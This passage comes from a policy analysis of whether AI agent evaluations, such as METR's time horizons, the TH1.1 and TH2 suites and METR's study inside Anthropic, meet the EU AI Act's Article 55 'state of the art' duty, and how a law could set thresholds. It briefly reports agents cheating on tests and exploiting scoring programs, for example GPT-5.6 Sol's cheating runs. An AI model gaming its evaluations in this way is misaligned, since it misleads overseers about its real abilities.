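The 80% horizon has hardly moved, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon has grown 2.6-fold in seven months. That is a doubling about every five months, close to the pace of METR's benchmark. Two success rates are little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the two-hour tasks used to estimate them. Still, the same records can support "slow progress" or "fast progress", depending on which success rate the reader cares about.

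Differences in how well people know the code explain part of the remaining gap. METR's human times come from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a job that METR would list at nine hours might take between 30 minutes and just under two hours by OpenAI's estimate. Naam puts this difference at no more than tenfold and concludes that it can't account for a 33-fold or 41-fold gap.

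Success also means different things in the two cases. The open-source maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half the code that passed the tests. A model might pass the tests 80% of the time but produce usable work only 40% of the time. With a β of 0.6, that drop in log-odds is equivalent to three doublings of task length, so counting only usable work would make the model's horizon about eight times shorter.

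Multiplied together, the two effects would shorten a horizon by a factor of about 40 to 140, enough to account for Naam's whole gap. This calculation is crude because the effects overlap and were measured on older models and small samples, but it shows that a long benchmark horizon and a short workplace horizon can both be correct.

Benchmark tasks also differ from real work in being self-contained. Lee points out that people in real workplaces sometimes don't know what needs doing until they have started, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Anthropic similarly warned, in a passage that Ftrain reposted, that the length of turns in Claude Code isn't directly comparable to a model's time horizon, partly because a turn ends whenever the model asks a question or the user interrupts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but the 99.9th percentile of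 its uninterrupted turns was about 42 minutes.

Naam is right to advise against treating a nine-hour benchmark horizon as evidence that an agent can take over nine hours of a researcher's work and produce a usable result. His stronger claim, that the benchmark trend is badly misleading about future growth, is based mostly on a few months of data at one success level.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

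From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3.

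Much of the public case rests on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier figure, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was about 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

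*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the other evidence. METR saw records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

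METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and considers this number highly uncertain too. If the pace has exactly doubled, on a simple reading it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without the use of AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and one person can work much faster without the whole company speeding up as much.

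Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had taken place and which of its findings depended on the redacted evidence. This helps, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

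METR accepts that growth in the baseline period, before October 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio of later to earlier growth. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. With a more typical earlier rate of 13 points, it would be about 1.5.

Naam adds that much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rebut this explanation, because Anthropic can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano's analysis doesn't settle how much of the gain came from AI, so it weakens METR's 80% figure more than METR's estimate of the overall pace.

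OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the same index. That is only 17% faster than the frontier's growth since late 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. The two companies use different versions of the index and different baselines, so this doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, but it does make a general doubling across the industry harder to believe.

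"Twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index always stands for the same amount of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that general capability may have no such scale, because a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in ability, or the reverse. If a point near the top of the index represented half as much real improvement as one lower down, a doubling in points per year would mean no acceleration. METR concedes that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

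Thezvi went much further than METR, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. The published evidence supports a faster pace on measurable tasks, but it gives much less reason to think the pace will keep rising. That depends on the bottlenecks, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

### Can anyone standardise this?

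A second laboratory can rerun a frozen task suite on the same model, but no one can repeat a month of real research, such as October 2026 at Anthropic. Measuring how much AI sped up that month's research requires knowing how fast the same people would have worked without it, which METR could only estimate from earlier years. An experiment comparing projects done with and without agents would give a better answer, but a company racing to release its next model has little reason to withhold agents from some projects.

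Measures of delegated work could become more uniform. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's September report used a framework from Epoch AI to sort agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. If every developer reported success rates for the same categories, an analyst could weight all their results by one fixed mix of tasks. In the example with monitoring and serving code, a fixed, even mix would give 52% in both periods, correctly showing that the model hadn't improved.

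The categories would still contain different work at different companies, and each company would judge its own successes. A common method would have to define when a task begins and ends, whose working time counts, and whether a result that needed ten minutes of correction is a success. Outside reviewers would need a random sample of the records to check the labels. The records contain research plans, so companies will want to redact details that the reviewers need.

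Shadow evaluations come closer to a repeatable test. The questions have to be new each time, but the time limit, budget, tools and grading form can stay the same. Evaluators could also mix the agents' papers with unpublished human ones and hide who wrote what, although the original authors would probably recognise work on their own question. The main limit is the labour of grading. Each paper takes experts days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues managed only two, and comparing five models on 20 questions would need 100 such reviews.

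## Where these evaluations stand on the legal scale

A provider that has to show it complied with Article 55 could point to four different things, which don't have equally good claims to be state of the art. It could say that it gave its agent long tasks and worked hard to bring out the model's full ability. It could quote a time horizon, or name a suite and version, such as TH1.1. It could also produce a study of how much AI speeds up its own research, like METR's at Anthropic.

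### Who decides what counts?

Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice explains how to tell which measures are state of the art or how to settle competing claims, as Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. They reason from the Code's glossary that if best practice is what providers accept, and the state of the art goes beyond best practice, then acceptance by providers can't be what makes a measure state of the art. They conclude that a wider group of experts, including academics, civil society and independent specialists, has to establish what the state of the art is.

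The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that helped write the memo, explains in a summary of the same title that anyone can advance the state of the art if their claims hold up, for example in peer review or when someone else reproduces the result. A measure must also be available (technically feasible for providers to adopt), proportionate, and open to checking by people other than the provider.

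The argument against relying on providers is convincing, particularly since the European Commission says the Safety and Security chapter is relevant to only a few of them. It is less clear what happens when experts disagree, as Witkin and METR do. A judge would still have to examine the method itself, as the German court expected for the middle standard.

In their guide to IT security, Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023) define the state of the art differently, as the measure available on the market that achieves the law's protective goal most effectively. Unlike Eder and colleagues, who include cost under proportionality, they leave it out of the definition and treat it as a separate question about what a particular company has to do.

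Suppose one test finds 90% of dangerous abilities and costs €100,000, while another finds 92% and costs €5 million. Under the IT security definition, the second test is state of the art, and a provider would need a separate argument for not buying it. Under the memo's criteria, the first might also qualify, unless the risk was serious or uncertain enough to justify the extra money. Article 55(1)(a) doesn't mention cost, which favours separating the question of whether a test is state of the art from the question of whether it is worth the money. But *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as an attempt to manage risk without compromising innovation, so cost almost certainly matters.

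Five criteria cover most of what these writers and the German court would want to know about an evaluation method: whether experts recognise it, whether it has been proven in practice, whether outsiders can reproduce its results, whether providers can obtain it, and how large its known errors are.

### How IT security specialists grade a measure

Companies in Germany have faced a similar problem since 2015, when the IT Security Act began to require state-of-the-art protection of critical systems. The EU's data protection law later used the same term. *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, acknowledges that neither law defines the term in detail. The guide by Bartels and colleagues comes from TeleTrusT, a German industry association, and ENISA helped publish the English edition. TeleTrusT's *State of the art* page calls the guide a starting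 point and no replacement for legal advice. It is not binding, but auditors, buyers and supervisors often refer to it, according to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025).

Bartels and colleagues grade each technical measure on two axes, recognition by experts and proof in practice. Each axis has set questions with three possible answers, and the assessor must justify every answer. The answers earn points, and the averages determine the measure's position on a chart. Security experts assess each contribution anonymously before a panel discusses it. But many of the people who produced the guide work for companies that sell security products, so the procedure doesn't fully avoid the problem that Eder and colleagues see in letting providers decide.

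A new way of encrypting email, for example, starts out as research. It becomes state of the art when companies can buy it. As more of them use it and written standards describe it, it moves towards the generally accepted rules. If someone then breaks the encryption, experts stop recommending it, and companies should stop using it even though it is still on sale.

Few AI evaluations are products in this sense. The nearest equivalent to entering the market is the point at which a provider can get a test and run it, or have someone else run it.

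### Long tasks with serious elicitation

There is a fairly good case that the general practice of running agents on long tasks meets the lowest standard, the generally accepted rules. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the large developers all do it. Samwald and colleagues include task-based evaluations among their examples of suitable methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, takes evaluators through designing a protocol, experimenting with elicitation, writing the code, running the test and debugging it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers, using the Code's elicitation requirement as a benchmark, and recorded details such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests.

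These organisations agree that evaluators should do this, but they agree much less on how. They use different budgets, scaffolds and rules for handling cheating. The field is also very young. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks, sorted into six categories. In most of the categories, between 58% and 77% of the papers were posted in 2026. The field is getting a lot of attention, but there has been little time to learn whether good test results were followed by safe releases.

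The middle standard requires good evidence that a practice works, but not that long a record. There is some evidence for this practice. Several organisations have used it with their own tasks, and it detects abilities that a quiz would miss. Its main errors are well known, and evaluators have workable ways to look for them, such as raising the token budget or reading transcripts. It is also available to providers, since Inspect is free and they can write their own tasks. The general practice therefore counts as state of the art. Its most basic parts, such as giving the agent proper tools, repeating runs and reading suspicious transcripts, are probably close to becoming generally accepted rules.

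The highest standard would require more than most evaluators do now. Chen and colleagues found that a single pass-or-fail result is less informative for longer tasks, and that researchers are turning to measures of what happened at each step. A provider that recorded only the final result of a 30-hour run might meet the state of the art today but would be behind the latest research.

### The time horizon

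Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians, found real faults in METR's calculation but kept its central idea, which is evidence that experts recognize the idea. They point out that the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading ability, also ties an abstract ability to something outside the test that people can interpret. The UK AI Security Institute's horizon for cybersecurity is further evidence, because the institute applied the idea to its own tasks and at the 80% level. METR's graph is also extremely famous, and Nguyen and Fithian note that *The New York Times* has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire", but fame is a poor guide to expert recognition.

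Only a handful of organisations calculate time horizons, and critics dispute what the hours mean, so there is too little agreement for a generally accepted rule. Outsiders can reproduce the calculation from METR's public data, but they can't reproduce the human completion times it uses.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest five things to check before trusting this kind of measure. The tasks should resemble the real work of interest. A simple model of ability and difficulty should fit the results. Human time should mean the same thing on every task and be measured well. It should also predict which tasks an AI system fails, and equal steps on the scale should represent equal gains. Their analysis tests only the last two conditions and assumes the others hold.

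In software, the time a task takes humans predicts failure well overall, but in other fields it often doesn't. METR found only a weak relationship for video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Any claim that the time horizon is state of the art therefore has to be limited to a specific field. The claim is reasonable for software and probably for cybersecurity, provided that the model's horizon lies within the range of the tasks and the evaluator reports the interval. It is unreasonable for AI research as a whole, which includes choosing questions and judging results.

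Even in software, a method can be state of the art for tracking progress and still be too coarse for a threshold, just as a doctor's scales can be good enough to follow a patient's weight over a year but useless for weighing out a drug.

Under the highest standard, METR's usual formula is already slightly out of date. A provider would have to consider Nguyen and Fithian's better-fitting versions and publish their diagnostic plots. This would matter mainly once suites contain longer tasks.

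### TH1.1 and TH2

In January 2026, TH1.1 had a good claim to be state of the art for measuring long software tasks. It was the best-documented suite of its kind, and its scores still distinguished the leading models. Its weak point was availability, because METR keeps most of the tasks private and can't test every model, so a provider couldn't simply decide to use it.

By May, METR had warned that the suite was unreliable above 16 hours. For the strongest models, TH1.1 was then obsolete but still available, like the broken encryption that is still on sale. But Article 55 also covers weaker models. The Act presumes systemic risk based on training compute, so a new model with a horizon of only two hours could fall under the duty. TH1.1 has plenty of suitable tasks for that model, so the suite can be state of the art for its provider even when it is obsolete for the provider of a much stronger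 model.

TH2 has the best claim to the highest standard because its longer tasks should suit the strongest models better. To meet the middle standard as well, it needs evidence that it works. METR's robustness checks provide some initial evidence, but outsiders need time to reanalyse the results, as Nguyen and Fithian did with TH1.1. If reanalysis takes a year and a version lasts ten months, each suite will be replaced before it is independently confirmed.

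No evaluation suite is likely to become a generally accepted rule while models improve at this pace. That would take years of use by many evaluators, and the suite would become too easy for the strongest models before then.

### Studies inside a laboratory

OpenAI's records of delegated work and METR's study at Anthropic come closest to measuring what regulators worry about, which is AI speeding up AI research. A task suite measures only some of the skills involved. Under the highest legal standard, a provider could hardly ignore a credible finding that the pace of its research had doubled.

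The case for the middle standard is much weaker. METR's estimate is very uncertain, nobody can repeat the study, and readers can't see the evidence that mattered most. Eder and colleagues want claims to be open to independent scrutiny, and The Future Society adds that empirical tests should give reproducible results. The Future Society accepts partial disclosure where publishing a method would raise security concerns. That might excuse redacting details of the method, but it doesn't make the conclusion easier to check.

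A provider would also have to find outsiders it trusts with its research plans, and few organisations could do the work. Most of these studies would need to become routine before running them could count as a generally accepted rule.

Studies inside the laboratory can still be useful under the Code, though not as the main evaluation. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires each provider's report on a model to describe how people have used it, including to develop other models, and how the provider intends to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. Such studies are good material for those parts of the report.

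### A worked example of the two-axis grading

The method of Bartels and colleagues can be used to score these judgements roughly. The questions in the table below are new and suited to AI evaluation, and each answer scores 1 (weak), 2 (moderate) or 3 (strong). The grades apply to use on the strongest models.

| | Long tasks with elicitation | Time horizon | TH1.1 | Studies inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
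| Do outside experts accept it for this purpose? | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Do several independent bodies use it? | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Recognition (average)** | **2.5** | **2.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| Have evaluators used it repeatedly on new models? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Can outsiders reproduce the results? | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Are its errors known and small enough? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Proof in practice (average)** | **2.0** | **1.7** | **1.3** | **1.0** |
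| Can a provider obtain it? | Yes | Yes | Only through METR | Rarely |

For a model with a two-hour horizon, TH1.1 would deserve a 2 for both its acceptance and its errors, which would raise its averages to 1.5 and 1.7.

TH1.1 and the laboratory studies are close together on the scale because experts no longer trust TH1.1 for the strongest models and the laboratory studies are too new to have gained their trust. An assessor also has to know whether expert acceptance of each method is rising or falling, which a chart of current positions doesn't show.

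The wording of a question can also change a score. The time horizon scores 1 for its errors because the intervals are so wide. An assessor who asked only whether the errors were known might give it 3, since METR publishes them in unusual detail. That would raise its average for proof in practice from 1.7 to 2.3.

A more serious weakness is that a suite can get good marks despite a fatal flaw. A suite with a 3 for repeated use, a 3 for reproduction and a 1 for error would average 2.3, even if it could no longer tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Bartels and colleagues don't check for this, because they assume that each measure suits its purpose and grade only how established it is. That may be acceptable for encryption software, but whether an AI evaluation suits its purpose can change when a single new model comes out. For Article 55, an assessor should first ask whether the test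 can still measure the model in question, and reject the test if it can't, whatever its average.

### Does constant revision count against a method?

A method can be state of the art even if its designers replace it every ten months. The generally accepted rules, the lowest standard, need time to settle, but legislatures refer to the state of the art, the middle standard, because they want the requirement to change over time. TeleTrusT plans a new edition of its guide every two years, and Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) describes the latest one as completely revised. Bartels and colleagues tell companies that installing updates is not enough, and that they have to compare a measure regularly with the alternatives on the market to show that it is still state of the art.

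Samwald and colleagues take a similar view of AI. They acknowledge that finding the most effective methods is still "an evolving challenge", and they would recognise an alternative as an advance in the state of the art if it gave equal or better safety more efficiently.

Still, revisions that correct mistakes should lower confidence, because they show that earlier results were wrong. Repeated corrections would suggest that the method hadn't worked properly in the first place. Extending a suite because models have outgrown it doesn't make the old results wrong, and repeated extensions would show that the method was keeping up. METR has made both kinds of revision, although its correction to the curve was small compared with the published intervals.

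Frequent revision also makes proof in practice harder to gather, since no version is in use for long. This affects a named suite most and the general practice of long-horizon evaluation least, because experience with one version carries over to the next. For example, an evaluator who learned from TH1.0 that agents exploit scoring programs can use that lesson with TH2.

### "Standardised" is harder to satisfy

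Article 55 requires protocols and tools that are standardised and up to date. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a standard usually presupposes a stable method that independent parties can apply with consistent results. They consider AI evaluation in general immature by this measure, though they don't discuss Article 55 specifically.

Another difficulty, according to Bartels and colleagues, is that as a security measure becomes standardised, it moves towards the legal category of generally accepted rules and risks being overtaken by something more advanced. A test that is both fully standardised and state of the art would have to sit near the border between the two categories, which they find rather difficult to draw.

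The legislature can't have intended "standardised" to require an official standard, even though that reading would give the word a clear meaning and regulators comparable results. The obligations have applied since August 2025, as Mougan and colleagues note, and Article 55(2) sets out what providers can rely on until a harmonised standard exists. If an official standard were required, the duty to evaluate would have had no content in the meantime.

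At the other extreme, a provider could write down its own protocol and apply it in the same way to every model. This would be easy to do and would let the provider adopt new methods quickly, but it would also let each company standardise a bad test. Results would be comparable only within one company, so a regulator could not use them to compare providers.

Requiring providers only to use the newest standardised protocol works where methods change slowly, but AI agents are improving quickly. If a committee revised an evaluation standard every two years, the interval that TeleTrusT aims for, the leading models' horizons would grow about 13-fold between revisions at METR's long-run growth rate, and more at the recent pace. A standard that was sensible when published might be useless for the strongest models well before its replacement. Requiring only that standard would in effect lower the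 duty from "state of the art" to the lowest step of the legal scale.

The reading that gives both words a meaning is that the procedure should be standardised but its contents can change. The procedure could specify how many runs evaluators do, how they check that the token budget was large enough, how they treat cheating and what they publish. The tasks, the scaffold and the monitoring model could change as better ones appeared. Bisconti and Galisai recommend a similar division for AI standards generally, with common standards for methods and evidence, and separate profiles that set thresholds for each sector.

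There are also good objections to standardising only the procedure and letting the task suite vary. Article 55 requires standardised *tools*, and a task suite looks like a tool. Two laboratories could follow the same procedure with different suites and report hours that aren't comparable. The procedure might also be so general that almost any test would satisfy it.

The wording about tools is the least troubling, since evaluators can share a framework such as Inspect while changing the tasks that run in it. Comparability is harder, and a common procedure would need to include reference models that every laboratory runs on its own suite. The danger of vagueness depends on the drafting, since a regulator could check compliance with "report the gain from the last doubling of the budget" but not with "use enough tokens".

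On this reading, the general practice could satisfy both parts of Article 55, but it doesn't fully do so yet because evaluators have no shared protocol at that level of detail. The Singaporean guide is a step towards one, but it covers only automatically marked evaluations, and long tasks also need people to read transcripts. The formula for the time horizon is already precise enough to standardise. A named suite could qualify only while it still suits the model under test. Studies inside a laboratory have no settled procedure.

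### Can a result that depends on the scaffold qualify?

Evaluation scores that vary with the scaffold, prompts and token budget are still meaningful if evaluators state those conditions, just as a boiling point is meaningful when the pressure is given. Samwald and colleagues require the provider's report to include these conditions, how the scores compare across different test settings, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

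The comparison with boiling points is limited because nobody can calculate a model's score in an untried scaffold the way physicists can calculate the boiling point at one pressure from the boiling point at another. Researchers also disagree about how much scaffolds matter. Chen and colleagues conclude that the scaffold, more than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and they list the division between the two as an open problem. METR's comparison of scaffolds suggests otherwise for those that are already good, but a regulator can't assume that this will hold for the next model.

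Specifying the test conditions is therefore easier than bounding the remaining variation, which has to be done by experiment. Bisconti and Galisai propose a workable method. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and random seeds for a baseline, then change the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the result changes. The result would count as reproducible if the measured property stays within limits that the standard has set in advance, even if the AI's outputs differ between runs.

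The Code's safety margin could then cover what the experiments miss. Samwald and colleagues require the margin to allow for tests that understate a model's ability and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Suppose a provider measures a horizon of 6 hours in a simple scaffold and 8 hours in its own product, and the next risk tier starts at 12 hours. If better setups had later raised the horizons of its earlier models by up to 30%, the provider should plan for 10.4 hours, which is below the tier. If those horizons had risen by up to 60%, it should plan for 12.8 hours and treat the model as having reached the tier.

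This works only if earlier models are a reliable guide, and they may not be, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A provider also needs records from the same kind of task, since the scaffold matters far more on some tasks than on others.

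## How a legal text could refer to them

A safety margin can allow for some uncertainty, but a legal text still has to specify what the provider measures and what follows from the result. The simplest way is to put a number in the law. For example, a legislature could require a provider to apply extra safeguards once its model's 50% time horizon exceeds 12 hours. METR's published results show how that rule would have worked in 2026.

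### A 12-hour threshold

METR first published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic would have had to apply the safeguards from 20 February. On 3 March METR corrected its curve, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, one minute below the 12-hour threshold. Anthropic could then have dropped the safeguards after eleven days, although nobody had changed the model or run it again. The regulator might reply that a one-minute difference is meaningless when the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The rule can't settle this dispute because it doesn't specify which published estimate counts or how certain it has to be.

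GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt if METR counts cheating runs as failures (11.3 hours), and covered if METR discards them (71 hours) or counts them as successes (over 270 hours). OpenAI would prefer the first method.

The legislature could name a scoring rule and a date, such as the day of release. To deal with the uncertainty, it could also compare the 12 hours with one end of the 95% interval instead of the best estimate. The choice of end matters a great deal:

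| Model | Best estimate | 95% interval | Estimate over 12 hours? | Lower end over 12 hours? | Upper end over 12 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (TH1.0) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (corrected) | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating fails | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | No | No | Yes |
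| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the lower end of the interval has to exceed 12 hours, the regulator must be nearly certain before it can act. Only Sol's result without its cheating runs qualifies, and METR didn't consider that result robust. A provider would also benefit from a small, noisy test, because a wider interval usually has a lower starting point.

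Using the upper end gives providers a better incentive, since adding long tasks to the suite would narrow the interval and could exempt a weaker model from the safeguards. But it also covers Opus 4.5, whose best estimate is under five hours. And once models saturate a suite, the upper end will exceed almost any threshold. Such broad coverage is defensible if the law treats an inconclusive test as a reason for caution. Anthropic (2024) adopted the same principle in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. If the company couldn't show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous capability threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it.

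### Naming a version, or following METR

The law also has to identify the test that produced the number. A static reference would name one version, such as TH1.1 as METR published it in January 2026. Everyone would know what the legislature had approved, and METR couldn't change a provider's duties by updating its website. But it would also preserve mistakes. The January version contained the error that METR corrected in March, so Opus 4.6's legal figure would have stayed at about 14.5 hours. A clause allowing corrections would fix that, though someone would have to decide whether a change is a correction or a new method.

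Obsolescence is harder to fix. After METR's warning in May, TH1.1 could still support a 12-hour threshold, because it has tasks both shorter and longer than that, but it could not support a second tier at 40 hours.

A dynamic reference to "METR's current method" would keep up with the models, but METR could then change legal duties without a vote, a consultation or an appeal. The number in the law would stay at 12 hours, but a change like the one from TH1.0 to TH1.1 would alter its meaning. METR also has no obligation to test every model or to keep publishing.

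EU law limits this kind of delegation. Since *Meroni* (1958), the EU's Court of Justice has held that EU institutions can't give outside bodies broad discretionary power. A static reference is legally safer because the legislature approves one fixed version and so makes the choice itself.

The Court dealt with a private measuring method in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022). The EU's Tobacco Products Directive limits a cigarette's tar emissions to 10 milligrams, measured by a method from ISO, the international standards organisation. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that smokers inhale more than the test measures, because their fingers and lips partly cover tiny holes in the filter that the measuring machine leaves open. The Court upheld the reference to the ISO method. It held that authorities could enforce the method against manufacturers who had access to the text, but not against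 the general public unless the EU had published it in its Official Journal.

The limit of 10 milligrams, like the figure of 12 hours, looks exact but depends on the test setup. METR's suite has a further problem, which is that most of its tasks are secret. While a tobacco company can buy the ISO standard, an AI provider can't read the tasks that would determine its duties. The Court hasn't ruled on a secret AI test, so the comparison is only suggestive. It would be safer to publish the method in full, let the AI Office hold the tasks in confidence, and give providers a way to challenge a faulty task.

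### Anthropic's checkpoint at two to eight hours

Anthropic tried for more than two years to tie safeguards to the length of task that a model can do. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) listed five tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys, and another was to add a feature to Flask, a popular tool for building websites. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, each with a budget of about $1,000. It reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

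Whether a model reached the threshold depended heavily on how its successes were spread across the five tasks. "At least half" of five means three, so a model that succeeded once on each of three tasks would reach the threshold with 3 successes in 50 tries, while one that succeeded every time on two tasks and never on the others would stay below it with 20. The rule still made some sense as an early warning, because Anthropic expected that it could easily improve a 10% success rate.

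IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* objects that a line like this is hard to relate to any amount of risk to society, and prefers limits stated as the added probability of a catastrophe, for example 0.01 percentage points. That is closer to what a regulator cares about, but such a limit would be harder to apply because nobody has a reliable way to turn test results into that probability.

In version 1.0, a model that reached the threshold would move to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which required stronger protection against theft and misuse, and Anthropic committed to pausing training if those protections weren't ready. The company described the five tasks as placeholders and soon replaced them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that when it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found it had used different tasks without amending the policy, although one reading of the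 text required an amendment first.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, turned the range into a "checkpoint", the ability to perform "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help, and named no specific tasks. Anthropic aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or to be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It would then also share an update on its progress and start testing for the full threshold, which included automating the work of an entry-level researcher. A model's failure to reach the checkpoint was enough to rule out the more dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, kept the checkpoint in nearly the same words.

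The LessWrong page *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* includes the objection that the company had downgraded a trigger for ASL-3 to a checkpoint without explaining why. The consequences did become weaker, since a company that "aims" to be close to a security standard can miss it without breaking its word. But the old tasks were a poor basis for a strict duty, and the company had already abandoned them.

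In the system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, Anthropic measured the checkpoint with two tests that gave opposite answers. One was a public METR task in which the agent writes a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Opus 4 did well enough in 15 of 46 trials, or 33%, against a line of 20%. Anthropic declared that test saturated and no longer valid for ruling the ability out. The other test used the hardest repairs in SWE-bench Verified, and no model in the four system cards from May to November 2025 reached its 50% line:

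| Model | Problems solved, on average | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% |

Even so, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* judged that its models were "arguably at this point". That was sensible, because METR's estimate for Sonnet 4.5 was then about two hours, the bottom of the range, and the SWE-bench test was an odd measure of the checkpoint. The test included every repair that annotators had estimated at over an hour, so some may have taken less than two hours, and its automatic tests may have rejected some correct solutions.

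So there is no clear date on which a Claude model passed the checkpoint. Anthropic's judgement differed from the result implied by the numerical threshold, and Anthropic followed its judgement. Passing the checkpoint also changed little, because Anthropic was already applying ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 and, as the *Claude 4.1 System Card* confirms, to Opus 4.1 as a precaution.

The next threshold, automating an entry-level researcher, soon had the same problem. Anthropic could rule the ability out if a model scored below 0.6 on an internal research suite, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. The company still concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, partly because none of the 18 employees it surveyed thought it had. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling the ability out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

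Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. The table of thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (2026), has no two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. A model reaches the threshold for automated AI research when it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer tries to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it relies on regular risk reports in which it makes the case for safety, and outside reviewers examine some of them.

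The new threshold reflects the danger more directly than a set of coding tasks, but it is harder to measure. Readers found the first wording ambiguous, and five weeks later Anthropic clarified that the threshold referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled by October 2026 resembles this threshold, but METR used a later baseline and attributed only part of the gain to AI. If progress was slower between 2018 and 2024 than in METR's baseline period, a smaller acceleration would reach Anthropic's threshold.

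By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, the ninth version since September 2023. A company can revise its own commitments this often, but it can also weaken them when a model gets close to the checkpoint. A law that used the checkpoint would need someone other than the provider to decide when to replace it.

### Lists that an authority updates

Article 51(3) of the AI Act already requires the Commission to keep some capability thresholds and benchmarks current. These help determine which models carry systemic risk, but they don't specify how providers should evaluate those models under Article 55.

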